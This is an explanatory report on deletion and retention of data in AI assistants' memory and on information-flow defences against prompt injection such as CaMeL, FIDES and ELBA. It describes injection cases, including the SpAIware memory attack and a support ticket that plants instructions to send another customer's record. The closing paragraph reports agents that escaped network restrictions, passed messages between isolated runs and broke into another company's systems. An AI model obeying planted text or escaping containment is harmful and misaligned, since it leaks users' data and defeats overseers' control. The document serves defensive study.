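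Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI leaves customer content out of its monitoring logs and stops storing responses. It does not cover stored conversations, files or search indexes, so a firm that uses those features still leaves copies there. Encrypted cache data can also stay on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours. If the assistant calls an MCP server run by another company, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the server receives.

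Anthropic's pages are somewhat inconsistent about how long it keeps data from ordinary use. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* to delete inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions, but *API and data retention* states that for most models it doesn't retain them by default. A cautious firm would plan for 30 days. Under zero retention, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the response, but it may keep flagged material for up to two years. It keeps transcripts from its managed agents until the customer deletes them. The customer's own software stores the memory tool's notes and controls how long they are kept.

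Zero data retention isn't normally available for the strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and five related models, on the grounds that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models until they can move to a new arrangement that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. A firm with neither option may have to choose between zero retention and stronger resistance to injected instructions, because Fable 5.1 resisted Gray Swan's fixed attacks better than Opus 5 did, but only Opus 5 is available under ordinary zero retention.

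Google keeps prompts, context and outputs sent through the Gemini developer interface for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. On its cloud platform, Google keeps prompts that it logs for abuse monitoring for up to 90 days. It does not encrypt those logs with the customer's keys, so they stay readable even if the customer destroys those keys. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from that logging. Others must take separate steps in several areas to reach zero retention, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. In an older version of Google's cloud documentation, the steps included turning off a cache that otherwise kept inputs for up to 24 hours.

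### A right to erasure and an order to preserve

The law can extend all these periods, but in the European Union it can also require erasure. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain cases. The right applies, for example, when the organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for, or when the person withdraws the consent on which the processing rested and no other legal ground remains. Organisations normally have a month to respond, and must usually tell anyone they disclosed the data to about the erasure.

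Moving customer 2214 from Ana to Ben does not by itself create a duty to erase anything, since the firm still needs the row. If customer 2214 validly asks for erasure, ending Ana's access does not satisfy the request, because the firm has to deal with the copies too. A model-written summary that identifies the customer is personal data, just as the row is.

The right has exceptions. The firm may keep data it needs to comply with EU or national law, such as a refund record that tax law requires, or to bring or defend a legal claim.

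A legal duty can override a promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the United States for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. The order covered conversations that users had deleted. It applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and to most developers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or developers with zero data retention. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

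OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to retain the logs already saved under the order and keep saving logs from certain accounts the plaintiffs had flagged. In a further dispute over evidence, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 would therefore have been wrong to expect it to disappear within 30 days. OpenAI had no such logs to preserve for developers with zero retention. This gives Ana's firm a reason to avoid making a copy when it can, instead of relying on a deletion date. The European exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so an American order can leave a company with conflicting obligations.

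### Notes that outlive their source

The firm has more control over the assistant's own memory, but deletion there is unreliable too. Ohrimenko gives examples from three commercial assistants. ChatGPT brought up a fact that the user had asked it to forget. A Copilot user removed a fact from "Saved memories" and asked the assistant to forget it, but the fact remained in the chat history and appeared in a later reply. After a Gemini user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, a reader could still work out the city from other replies. These are single demonstrations, so they do not show how often the problem occurs.

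Ohrimenko also measured what happens when a user tells a model to forget something. The test used 100 invented people, each with ten facts, and two small OpenAI models that kept the conversation in memory. After a request to remove one fact, gpt-4.1-nano still answered 96% of the questions about removed facts correctly, and gpt-5-nano answered 98.5%. On a second set of questions, gpt-5-nano's accuracy on the removed facts rose from 89% to 95%, perhaps because the request to forget had just repeated them. A request to forget is an instruction in the prompt, and the model may not follow it, just as it may not follow an instruction to look up only Ana's customers.

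Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, leaves deletion to ordinary software. For each reply, it records which earlier messages were in the context. To delete message m, it removes the whole set

$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\, m \in \text{context}(m')} \text{Dep}(m')$$

The deleted set contains the item m, every reply the model wrote with m in its context, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in its context, and so on. After deletion, the models answered 2.5% of the questions about removed facts, close to the 1% to 1.7% that models with no memory answered by guessing. They still answered all the questions about the other facts.

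Searching for similar text and deleting the matches did much worse. In a smaller test, one setting left 9% of the questions about removed facts answerable and cut accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%. A setting aggressive enough to match DeLLM's deletions cut accuracy on the other facts to 25.8%.

The record of contexts covers only what the model wrote. If the user mentions in a separate message that they run beside the Seine, DeLLM has no link from that message to the one about Paris. DeLLM also has to limit the model to a few earlier messages at a time (five in these tests), because otherwise one deletion could remove most of a conversation.

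*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that existing memory systems are bad at forgetting information on request. Its benchmark contains 135 requests to forget across 50 long conversations. Each conversation has a matching version without the requests, so that a system can't earn credit for "forgetting" something it never stored. To pass, a system must remove the requested information, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn similar facts, and withstand simple attempts to extract the information, such as role-playing and yes-or-no guesses. The researchers tested six memory systems with three language models. None passed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed none. Some left information that the simple attacks could extract, while others deleted far more than the user had asked.

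Even when a memory system removes the right notes, their text can remain in its files. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) gave mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, six messages containing three secrets. They then searched for the related memories and deleted every match. No live memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still on the disk. One reason is that mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history file.

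### Text from deleted embeddings

Assistants usually search their memory and documents with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Software can partly recover the passage from its embedding by guessing a text, computing the guess's embedding, and revising the guess until its embedding is close to the original.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested whether deletion prevents this. They put 5,000 records into each of three search systems and deleted 500. In ChromaDB, ordinary queries no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings by reading the index file directly. The FAISS index they used cannot delete embeddings. They couldn't read Weaviate's files, but the files grew after the deletion.

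Researchers recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. The reconstructed sentences were poor, and the method recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, so success depends heavily on the kind of text. But an attacker who obtains an old backup gets the same embeddings, and a better reconstruction program may appear while the firm still holds that backup.

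The researchers propose encrypting the embeddings and, when the firm deletes them, destroying the key. This cut recovery to zero in their tests, but it works only if the key is really gone. They found that a key deleted from an ordinary SQLite database can remain readable in unused parts of the file, so they recommend storing keys in special hardware.

### Planted instructions in memory

An attacker's text can persist just as a customer's data can. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the SpAIware attack of 2024, in which a malicious website or document could plant instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, even if the user never reopened the malicious page. It did this by loading an invisible image whose address contained their text.

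A ticket could do the same to Ana's assistant by getting it to save a note that every refund email should also go to a second address. The firm could then delete the ticket and block its author, but the note would remain and the assistant would load it into new conversations. Blocking the second address would stop the leak but leave the note in place, and its instruction might work again through another route.

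The paper attributes the attack partly to the app treating memory as a trusted record of the user's preferences, even though outsiders could influence its contents. The firm therefore needs to check notes both when the assistant writes them and when it reads them. It also has to store each note's origin with the note, because software that tracks one session at a time loses the link to the source when the session ends. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that saves a confidential forecast one day and puts it into a report three days later, with nothing in the second session to show where it came from.

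### Checking memory again

Access control can still do a good deal after the first read, provided the application applies it to its own copies. The simplest measure is to check permissions whenever the assistant loads a note. Let S(n) be the set of rows that the model had in its context when it wrote note n, and let P(r, u, t) be true if user u may read row r at time t. The application should load the note only when

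$$P(r, u, t) \text{ is true for every } r \in S(n)$$

Suppose the assistant writes a note at 10:01 about the refunds of customers 2214 and 2290. Ana is allowed to read both customers' rows at that time, so she may use the note. After 10:05 she may read only customer 2290's row, so the application withholds the note. The application can write her a new one from that row. It doesn't have to judge what a note reveals, but it does need a complete list of the note's sources. If a note draws on an earlier note, its list must include the earlier note's rows.

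The safest response to a revocation is to end every session that contains the row, cancel any pending tool calls, and start again with data Ana may still read. Otherwise an email that the assistant drafted at 10:04 might go out at 10:06. Ana loses the rest of her conversation, but the application doesn't have to work out which later messages depended on the row. Ending the session can't erase what Ana remembers or has written down.

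These measures prevent the assistant from using the data for Ana, but they don't protect against someone who copies the disk, because the withheld notes are still on it.

### Destroying the keys

Encryption can make the remaining copies unreadable, including those in backups that the firm can't edit. But Ameur and colleagues showed that giving each record its own key is not enough. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations while a language model wrote summaries and facts into memory. They then deleted the 71 messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file and all the current keys.

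| Method of deletion | Secrets exposed, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion, no encryption | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| A shared key for each period | 67 |
| Linera, linking each note to its three likeliest sources | 13 |
| Linera, linking each note to everything in the context | 0 |

Separate keys protected the deleted messages themselves. The attacker found the secrets in the notes, because the model had copied them there and the notes had their own keys. (The 13 cases in the fourth row exposed only a secret's topic, such as the existence of a door code.)

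Linera, the researchers' own system, makes the key of each note depend on the keys of its sources:

$$k_{\text{note}} = H(k_1, \ldots, k_m, r)$$

Here k₁ to kₘ are the keys of everything in the context when the model wrote the note, r is a secret value for that note, and H is a function that nobody can feasibly compute without all its inputs. To forget a message, the system changes its master secret so that it can no longer produce that message's key but can still produce the keys of other messages. It then also can't produce the keys of notes based on the forgotten message, or of notes based on those notes, so the firm does not have to find the copies.

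The drawback is that useful notes become unreadable too. If a note depends on f messages and the firm forgets a random fraction p of all messages, the note survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 73.0% of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time. The four-message notes also produced better answers even before any deletion, and rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages restored the quality of the answers in both cases. But when the researchers added Linera to mem0, which shows its model the last ten messages, only 3 of 130 memories survived in one test.

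The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and larger models may copy secrets more or less often. The guarantee does not cover a fact that the customer repeats in another message, a plain-text trace in a monitoring system, or a provider's log.

The firm would not destroy the key to the customer's row when Ana is reassigned, because Ben needs it. The firm could encrypt her assistant's copy under a separate key, base the notes' keys on that key, and destroy the separate key when she loses access. If the customer validly asks for erasure, the firm can also destroy the key to the row.

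### Audit logs

The firm also wants a record of what the assistant did, because if customer 2214's details leak, an investigator needs to know who read them. The record also helps with erasure, since it shows where copies may have gone. But if the log includes full tool results, it contains another copy of the row.

Some systems favour keeping records over deleting data. Kumiho, a memory system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), keeps every old version for auditing and hides outdated ones from ordinary searches without erasing them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy among the field's open problems.

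A partial solution is to log the access and leave out the contents:

```
10:00  ana  query_customers  2214  refund_date,email  allowed
```

The firm can store the contents separately, encrypted with a key specific to that customer, and destroy the key when the data should be deleted. The log entry is still personal data because it identifies the customer, so it needs a legal basis and a deletion date of its own.

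Replacing a value with a hash, a fingerprint computed from it, does not reliably hide the value when there are few possibilities. A refund date within the past year has only 365, so anyone with the log can hash each date and see which one matches. A hash that requires a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret, and after the firm destroys the key, nobody can check a guess.

Once the contents are gone, an investigator can establish that Ana's assistant read the row at 10:00, but not what the row contained. If the firm needs to prove what the assistant told a customer, it has to keep the text. Whether it may do so after an erasure request depends on the exceptions in Article 17. A court order to preserve the contents would also require the firm to stop destroying their encryption keys, because the contents cannot be read without them.

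## System designs that track where data may go

An assistant spreads data as it works, which makes the data hard to delete later, so the firm may do better to limit in advance where data can go. It can start by limiting what the assistant can do in a single conversation. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together make data theft easy: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Ana's assistant meets all three when it opens a ticket, because the ticket is untrusted content and the assistant can also read customers' rows and send email.

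Software companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they can't do this for a customer who combines tools from several suppliers. Someone who adds a mail tool to an assistant that reads private files may complete the dangerous combination without noticing, because each tool looks harmless by itself. Willison advises these users to avoid that combination.

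### Removing one of the conditions

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. The last is broader than Willison's version because it covers deleting a record as well as sending one. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

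The firm could apply the rule to Ana's assistant in several ways.

| What the firm takes away | What the assistant can still do | What Ana loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Look up rows and send email, using only text from staff | Help with tickets, which customers write |
| Private data | Read tickets and answer from public help pages | Refund dates and everything else about a customer |
| Sending email unsupervised | Read tickets and rows, and draft replies | Time, because she has to check every email |

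Only the last version suits her job. Meta would also let an agent email trusted recipients without supervision, but an attacker may be a registered customer.

An agent can sometimes switch configurations partway through a session. In Meta's example, it browses the internet first and then loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. Injected text from a web page may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

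Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection. The rule doesn't cover false statements in the agent's answers, and a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

### Deciding on actions before reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably meet this standard, so their six patterns restrict what an agent can do.

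| Pattern | How Ana's assistant would work | What remains possible, or what she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "send refund date", and never receives the result | It can't handle a request outside the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads the ticket | A ticket can change what an email contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each ticket and returns only yes or no | A ticket can cause a wrong answer about itself |
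| Two models | One model plans, and another reads the ticket but has no tools | A ticket can change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program before the program reads anything | A ticket can still change those values |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the request once the model has turned it into a database query | The answer can't reflect details of the request |

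The last pattern mainly protects against the person making the request. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a search of current offers, and the application removes the customer's words before the model writes its answer.

Map-reduce can be very robust for suitable questions, but it doesn't help Ana reply to tickets. If she asks how many of today's 30 tickets mention a late refund, and ordinary software adds up the answers, a malicious ticket can change the count by only one.

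### Labels for secrecy and trust

These patterns restrict actions by the order in which the assistant plans and reads. Information-flow control restricts them by what the data is. Each piece of data carries a confidentiality label, which can simply be the set of people who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have influenced it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use Denning's lattice of security classes for both. When a value z draws on x and y, the join rule gives

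$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

and z counts as trusted only if both x and y do.

Software then checks the labels before each tool call. One check permits a consequential action only if the decision to call the tool, and the arguments, came from trusted data. The other applies when data leaves the system. It permits a message to a set of recipients R only if all of them may read the contents:

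$$R \subseteq \text{readers}(\text{data})$$

This second check would have stopped the attack in which an injected ticket asked for customer 2214's record. Leaving aside other staff, only Ana and customer 2214 may read that row, so the check blocks the email to customer 2290, even though the model followed the injection and ordinary permissions allowed every step. The trust check would also have stopped the email, but it would block an honest reply to customer 2290 too, since the assistant has read the ticket by then. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore allow a tool call that sends data if it passes either check. Customer 2290 can then receive their own refund date after the assistant has read their ticket, and Ana can deliberately share something more widely if no untrusted text influenced the decision.

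The hard part is labelling what a language model writes. Anything in the model's context can influence its output, so the safe rule is to give the output the join of all the labels in the context. This rule catches the leak to the courier that a monitor of finished messages had to let through. If the assistant has read that customer 2214 is in arrears, the word "Tuesday" in its next email inherits the label on that customer's row, and the email is blocked because the label doesn't permit the courier to read it. The rule would also block an assistant that always chose Tuesday, even though that choice would reveal nothing about the arrears.

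### Ana's request through two models

Suppose Ana types, "Send customer 2290 the refund date, at the address in ticket 5512." The ticket also quotes a message from someone else, which contains injected text telling any assistant to use a different address and include customer 2214's record.

In April 2023 Willison proposed dividing such a task between two language models.

1. The planning model receives Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not read the ticket.
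2. The application fetches the ticket and stores it under the name `$ticket`. The planning model receives only the name.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts an address from the ticket. The application stores this as `$address`.
4. The application looks up the refund date and stores it as `$date`.
5. The planning model proposes an email of `$date` to `$address`, and the application fills in the values.

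The request for customer 2214's record fails because the planning model never sees the request and the reading model can't query the database. But the reading model may still return the attacker's address, and the planning model would then send the email there without having seen the malicious text.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this flaw. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that its planning model writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python. For Ana's request, the program might be:

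```
ticket  = read_ticket(5512)
address = ask_reader("Find the reply address", ticket)
date    = query_customers(2290, "refund_date")
send_email(to=address, body=date)
```

A special interpreter runs the program one step at a time and attaches tags to every value.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `address` | The ticket, through the reading model | Ana, customer 2290 |
| `date` | The customer database | Ana, customer 2290 |

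Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks whether the address belongs to a permitted reader of the date. The email goes out if the address is the one registered for customer 2290, but if it is the attacker's, the interpreter stops and asks Ana. It would also stop if the customer really had a new address, because the tags can't distinguish that address from the attacker's.

The design also has a privacy benefit. The planning model needs to be capable, but the reading model can be much smaller and might run on the firm's own machines. The company that provides the planning model would then receive Ana's request but not the ticket or the row, so the firm would have fewer copies to withdraw later.

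CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also uses more tokens, partly because a single task involves two models. The developers also identified side channels, through which information can leak without appearing in any message. For example, a program might load a page from an outside website once for each overdue invoice. The requests would contain no private data, but whoever runs the website could count them to learn how many invoices are overdue.

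### What FIDES does differently

CaMeL fixes its program before reading anything, so the program can't adapt much to what a ticket contains. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step as results arrive. FIDES hides a result only if adding it would give the model's context a more restrictive label. The planning model can therefore read a ticket's number and date, which come from the firm's own system, but sees a variable name in place of the body.

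Suppose Ana asks the assistant to open a return if ticket 5512 requests one. The planning model needs only a yes or no from the ticket. FIDES can restrict the reading model to those two answers and label the result as untrusted and carrying at most one bit. A policy may allow the assistant to act on an answer with that label. The ticket's writer could still cause the assistant to open a return wrongly, but couldn't pass a new instruction to the planning model, because one bit is too small to hold one.

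The planning model may also open the whole ticket, but this makes its context untrusted, and the trust check blocks most consequential actions from then on.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They compared it with an ordinary assistant that had the same label checks but no hidden variables. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

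| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%. In many of the remaining banking failures, the task required the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked the resulting payments as intended.

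Without the checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. This result depends on correct labels, however. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a firm won't have a list of the fields that attackers will use.

FIDES's guarantee covers the data in a message but deliberately excludes what an observer can infer from the assistant's choice of actions. If the assistant sends the courier a standard notice only for customers who have paid, the notice can be entirely public, but its arrival still reveals who has paid. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, which would rule this out, but judged it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the assistant from using any publicly visible tool after reading private data.

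### Planning again after reading

ELBA, described in Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova's *Language-Based Agent Control* (first posted in May 2026), gives the model more freedom to respond to what it reads. The model writes programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type states what outside effects it may have. Software checks the type before the program runs and rejects any program that could do more than the policy allows. A program can also call the model again with newly read data to write another program under the same or tighter restrictions. An existing software library keeps a label covering everything the program has read so far and blocks calls that the label rules out.

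Ana's assistant could therefore read a ticket and then decide what to look up, which a fixed plan doesn't allow. What it had read would still limit its later actions.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 chat tasks, using four recent models. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. Differences of a few tasks out of 21 could be chance, but with policies on, ELBA also completed more of the 105 attacked versions of the tasks. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mostly because it calls the model again after reading.

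The chat tasks favour a design like ELBA's. Costa and colleagues classify about 43% of them as requiring the assistant to choose its actions according to what it reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks, so the comparison doesn't establish that ELBA would beat CaMeL across the whole benchmark. Both systems completed far fewer chat tasks with the policies on.

### Label creep

Labels accumulate because the join rule only ever makes them stricter. Suppose the planning model in Ana's conversation reads its results directly.

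1. Ana asks about customer 2214's refund. Text based on the conversation may now go only to Ana and customer 2214.
2. She asks about customer 2290. The only reader whom both rows have in common is Ana.
3. She asks the assistant to email the courier the firm's holiday opening hours. The hours are on the firm's website, but the model writes the email in a context that contains both rows, so the check refuses it.

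This buildup of labels is called label creep. A new conversation would clear the labels, unless the assistant loaded a note it had saved about either customer.

The obvious remedy is to divide the work among several agents so that fewer of them handle private data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, November 2026) used a simulation without language models to examine how much this helps. The simulation represented each agent as a point in a network and each task as a set of tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, which spread to every agent that received the data. The study measured loss of usefulness as the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

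The ideal network for a task linked exactly the agents that had to exchange results. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, a network that sent everything through a central coordinator lost about five percentage points more than this ideal, and a ring lost about three points more. A network in which every agent could contact every other lost no more than the ideal. Direct links helped because the data didn't pass through agents that had no use for it.

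Adding agents also reduced the loss, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents. But more agents meant more links to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190.

Even the ideal network lost some usefulness, partly because the measure counts the sensitive calls themselves as lost. With four such calls in a 20-call task, no arrangement could bring the loss below 20%. The figures support the conclusion that rearranging agents prevents avoidable spreading but can't help a step that needs the sensitive data. They don't predict how many tasks would fail, because a real policy would allow many of the sensitive calls. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to lower labels.

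More precise tracking would be another remedy. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds which messages influenced an answer, then has the model answer again using only those messages. The email about opening hours could then lose both customers' labels. Cai and colleagues instead compare the meaning of an output with its possible sources. If they find no match, they replace or remove a source and test whether the model would still take the same action.

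In 400 test scenarios they wrote themselves, their method had an F1 score of 0.928 for detecting which sources had reached which actions, against 0.522 for a FIDES-style system. FIDES was built to block calls, not to trace influence, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it protects data. Their method examines logs afterwards, so it can't stop an email from being sent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still lists accurate labelling of model outputs as an open problem.

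### Lowering a label and asking a person

Declassification is the authorised lowering of a confidentiality label. Its counterpart for integrity is endorsement, in which an authorised person or rule accepts untrusted data as trusted for some purpose. If Ana reads a ticket and endorses it, the assistant can act on its contents without failing the trust check.

Kolluri and colleagues used endorsement to reduce how often an assistant has to ask for approval. Suppose a customer's email lists ten changes to an account. If the assistant reads the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve each change, whereas one endorsement of the email covers all ten. Their system, Prudentia, adds this option to FIDES. It also gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, and prompts it to justify opening a hidden value before doing so.

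On AgentDojo with the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals or endorsements across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. The researchers ran the test without human participants, counting the points at which a person would have had to decide and assuming that the person would say yes.

How much CaMeL and FIDES reduce an assistant's usefulness depends on what they are compared with. The usual comparison is between a defended assistant that may never ask for help and an undefended one that acts without permission, but many products ask before every consequential action. When Kolluri and colleagues required this of an ordinary assistant running on o3-mini, it could complete only 24.3% of the tasks without a person. FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. If Ana would otherwise have to approve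 every email, label checks could spare her some of that work.

Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue, the inattention that frequent requests cause, though Kolluri and colleagues did not measure this. Experts can have such lapses too. Willison notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message in 2025 while jet-lagged.

Endorsement makes each decision more important, though. If Ana skims a long ticket, misses an injected sentence and endorses the whole text, the assistant may act on that sentence without asking again. If she had been asked to approve a single email instead, she would at least have seen the recipient. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to later work but suggest showing users the data's labels and origin, since an attacker can't alter the labels.

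They chose not to offer declassification in the same way, because whether private data may be shared further depends heavily on the recipient and the occasion. They preferred to have the user approve each disclosure. For example, Ana may be happy to send customer 2214's address to the courier for one delivery without making it available to all couriers.

Shim and colleagues give part of this decision to a language model. Their system, FlowSeal, intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data, regardless of the assistant's reasoning. When a call might release a protected record, a separate model compares the record with the proposed output. That model doesn't receive the conversation, so an outsider can't use the conversation to influence its decision. In the researchers' tests, at most 3.3% of protected items leaked, and the assistant completed 72.4% of its ordinary tasks, compared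 with 75.9% under the best alternative defence. However, the study didn't cover prompt injection, and the separate model can still misjudge an output.

### Whether to treat the model as untrusted

All these designs place the final decision outside the model that does the work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this is necessary however well behaved the model seems. The paper reviews eleven real attacks on agents and finds that every one involved a failure to control information flow. A written policy is also easier to tighten safely than a model's judgement, because narrowing what the policy allows preserves its existing prohibitions, whereas retraining a model might not preserve them.

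Critics can point out that the policies reduce the number of tasks models complete, and that models are improving. Zhou and colleagues' results partly support this. With the policies switched off, all four of their models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's standard attacks. In that test, the policies therefore roughly halved the number of completed tasks without stopping any attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

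But those attacks were fixed and well known. The researchers then simulated a failed model by making it follow the injected text as instructions. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model, and with policies none did. The value of the policies therefore depends on how often models fail against attackers who adapt. Google DeepMind's tests with teams of attacking agents suggest that models still fail often enough for the policies to matter.

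Writing the policy is a harder problem. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An assistant's task changes with each request, and a rule such as "don't share sensitive data" requires someone to define "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes software that translates such instructions into formal rules and checks that the two agree. It concedes that any such automated check would be fallible because ordinary language is ambiguous. Some of the policy work may also fall on people like Ana. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies.

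Labels can be wrong as well. If the firm marks its suppliers' invoices as trusted and an attacker takes over a supplier's mail account, the checks will let the attacker's instructions through. A verified signature helps establish who sent a document but not whether its contents are safe, and the paper warns against granting trust on that basis alone. Labelling everything from outside as untrusted avoids this mistake but brings back label creep.

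The position is weakest on tasks that require open-ended reading. A programmer may want an agent to learn how to use an unfamiliar service from its online documentation, which means following instructions written by strangers. Ana wants much the same when she tells her assistant to deal with a ticket. A yes-or-no answer can't convey enough for either job, and if the planning model reads the full text, the checks block most of its subsequent actions. The paper compares the problem to that of a web browser, which runs code from many sites but gives each limited authority. It acknowledges that agents have no equivalent yet, partly because it is hard to tell where an instruction came from once it is in the model's context.

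Another objection is that a sufficiently capable model will escape any containment system. The OpenAI agents that got past their network restrictions through a shared package service also used it to exchange messages between runs that were supposed to be isolated. They then broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The paper treats this as a failure of one implementation, not of containment in general, but acknowledges that sound containment is hard to build and check when it depends on large, general-purpose services.
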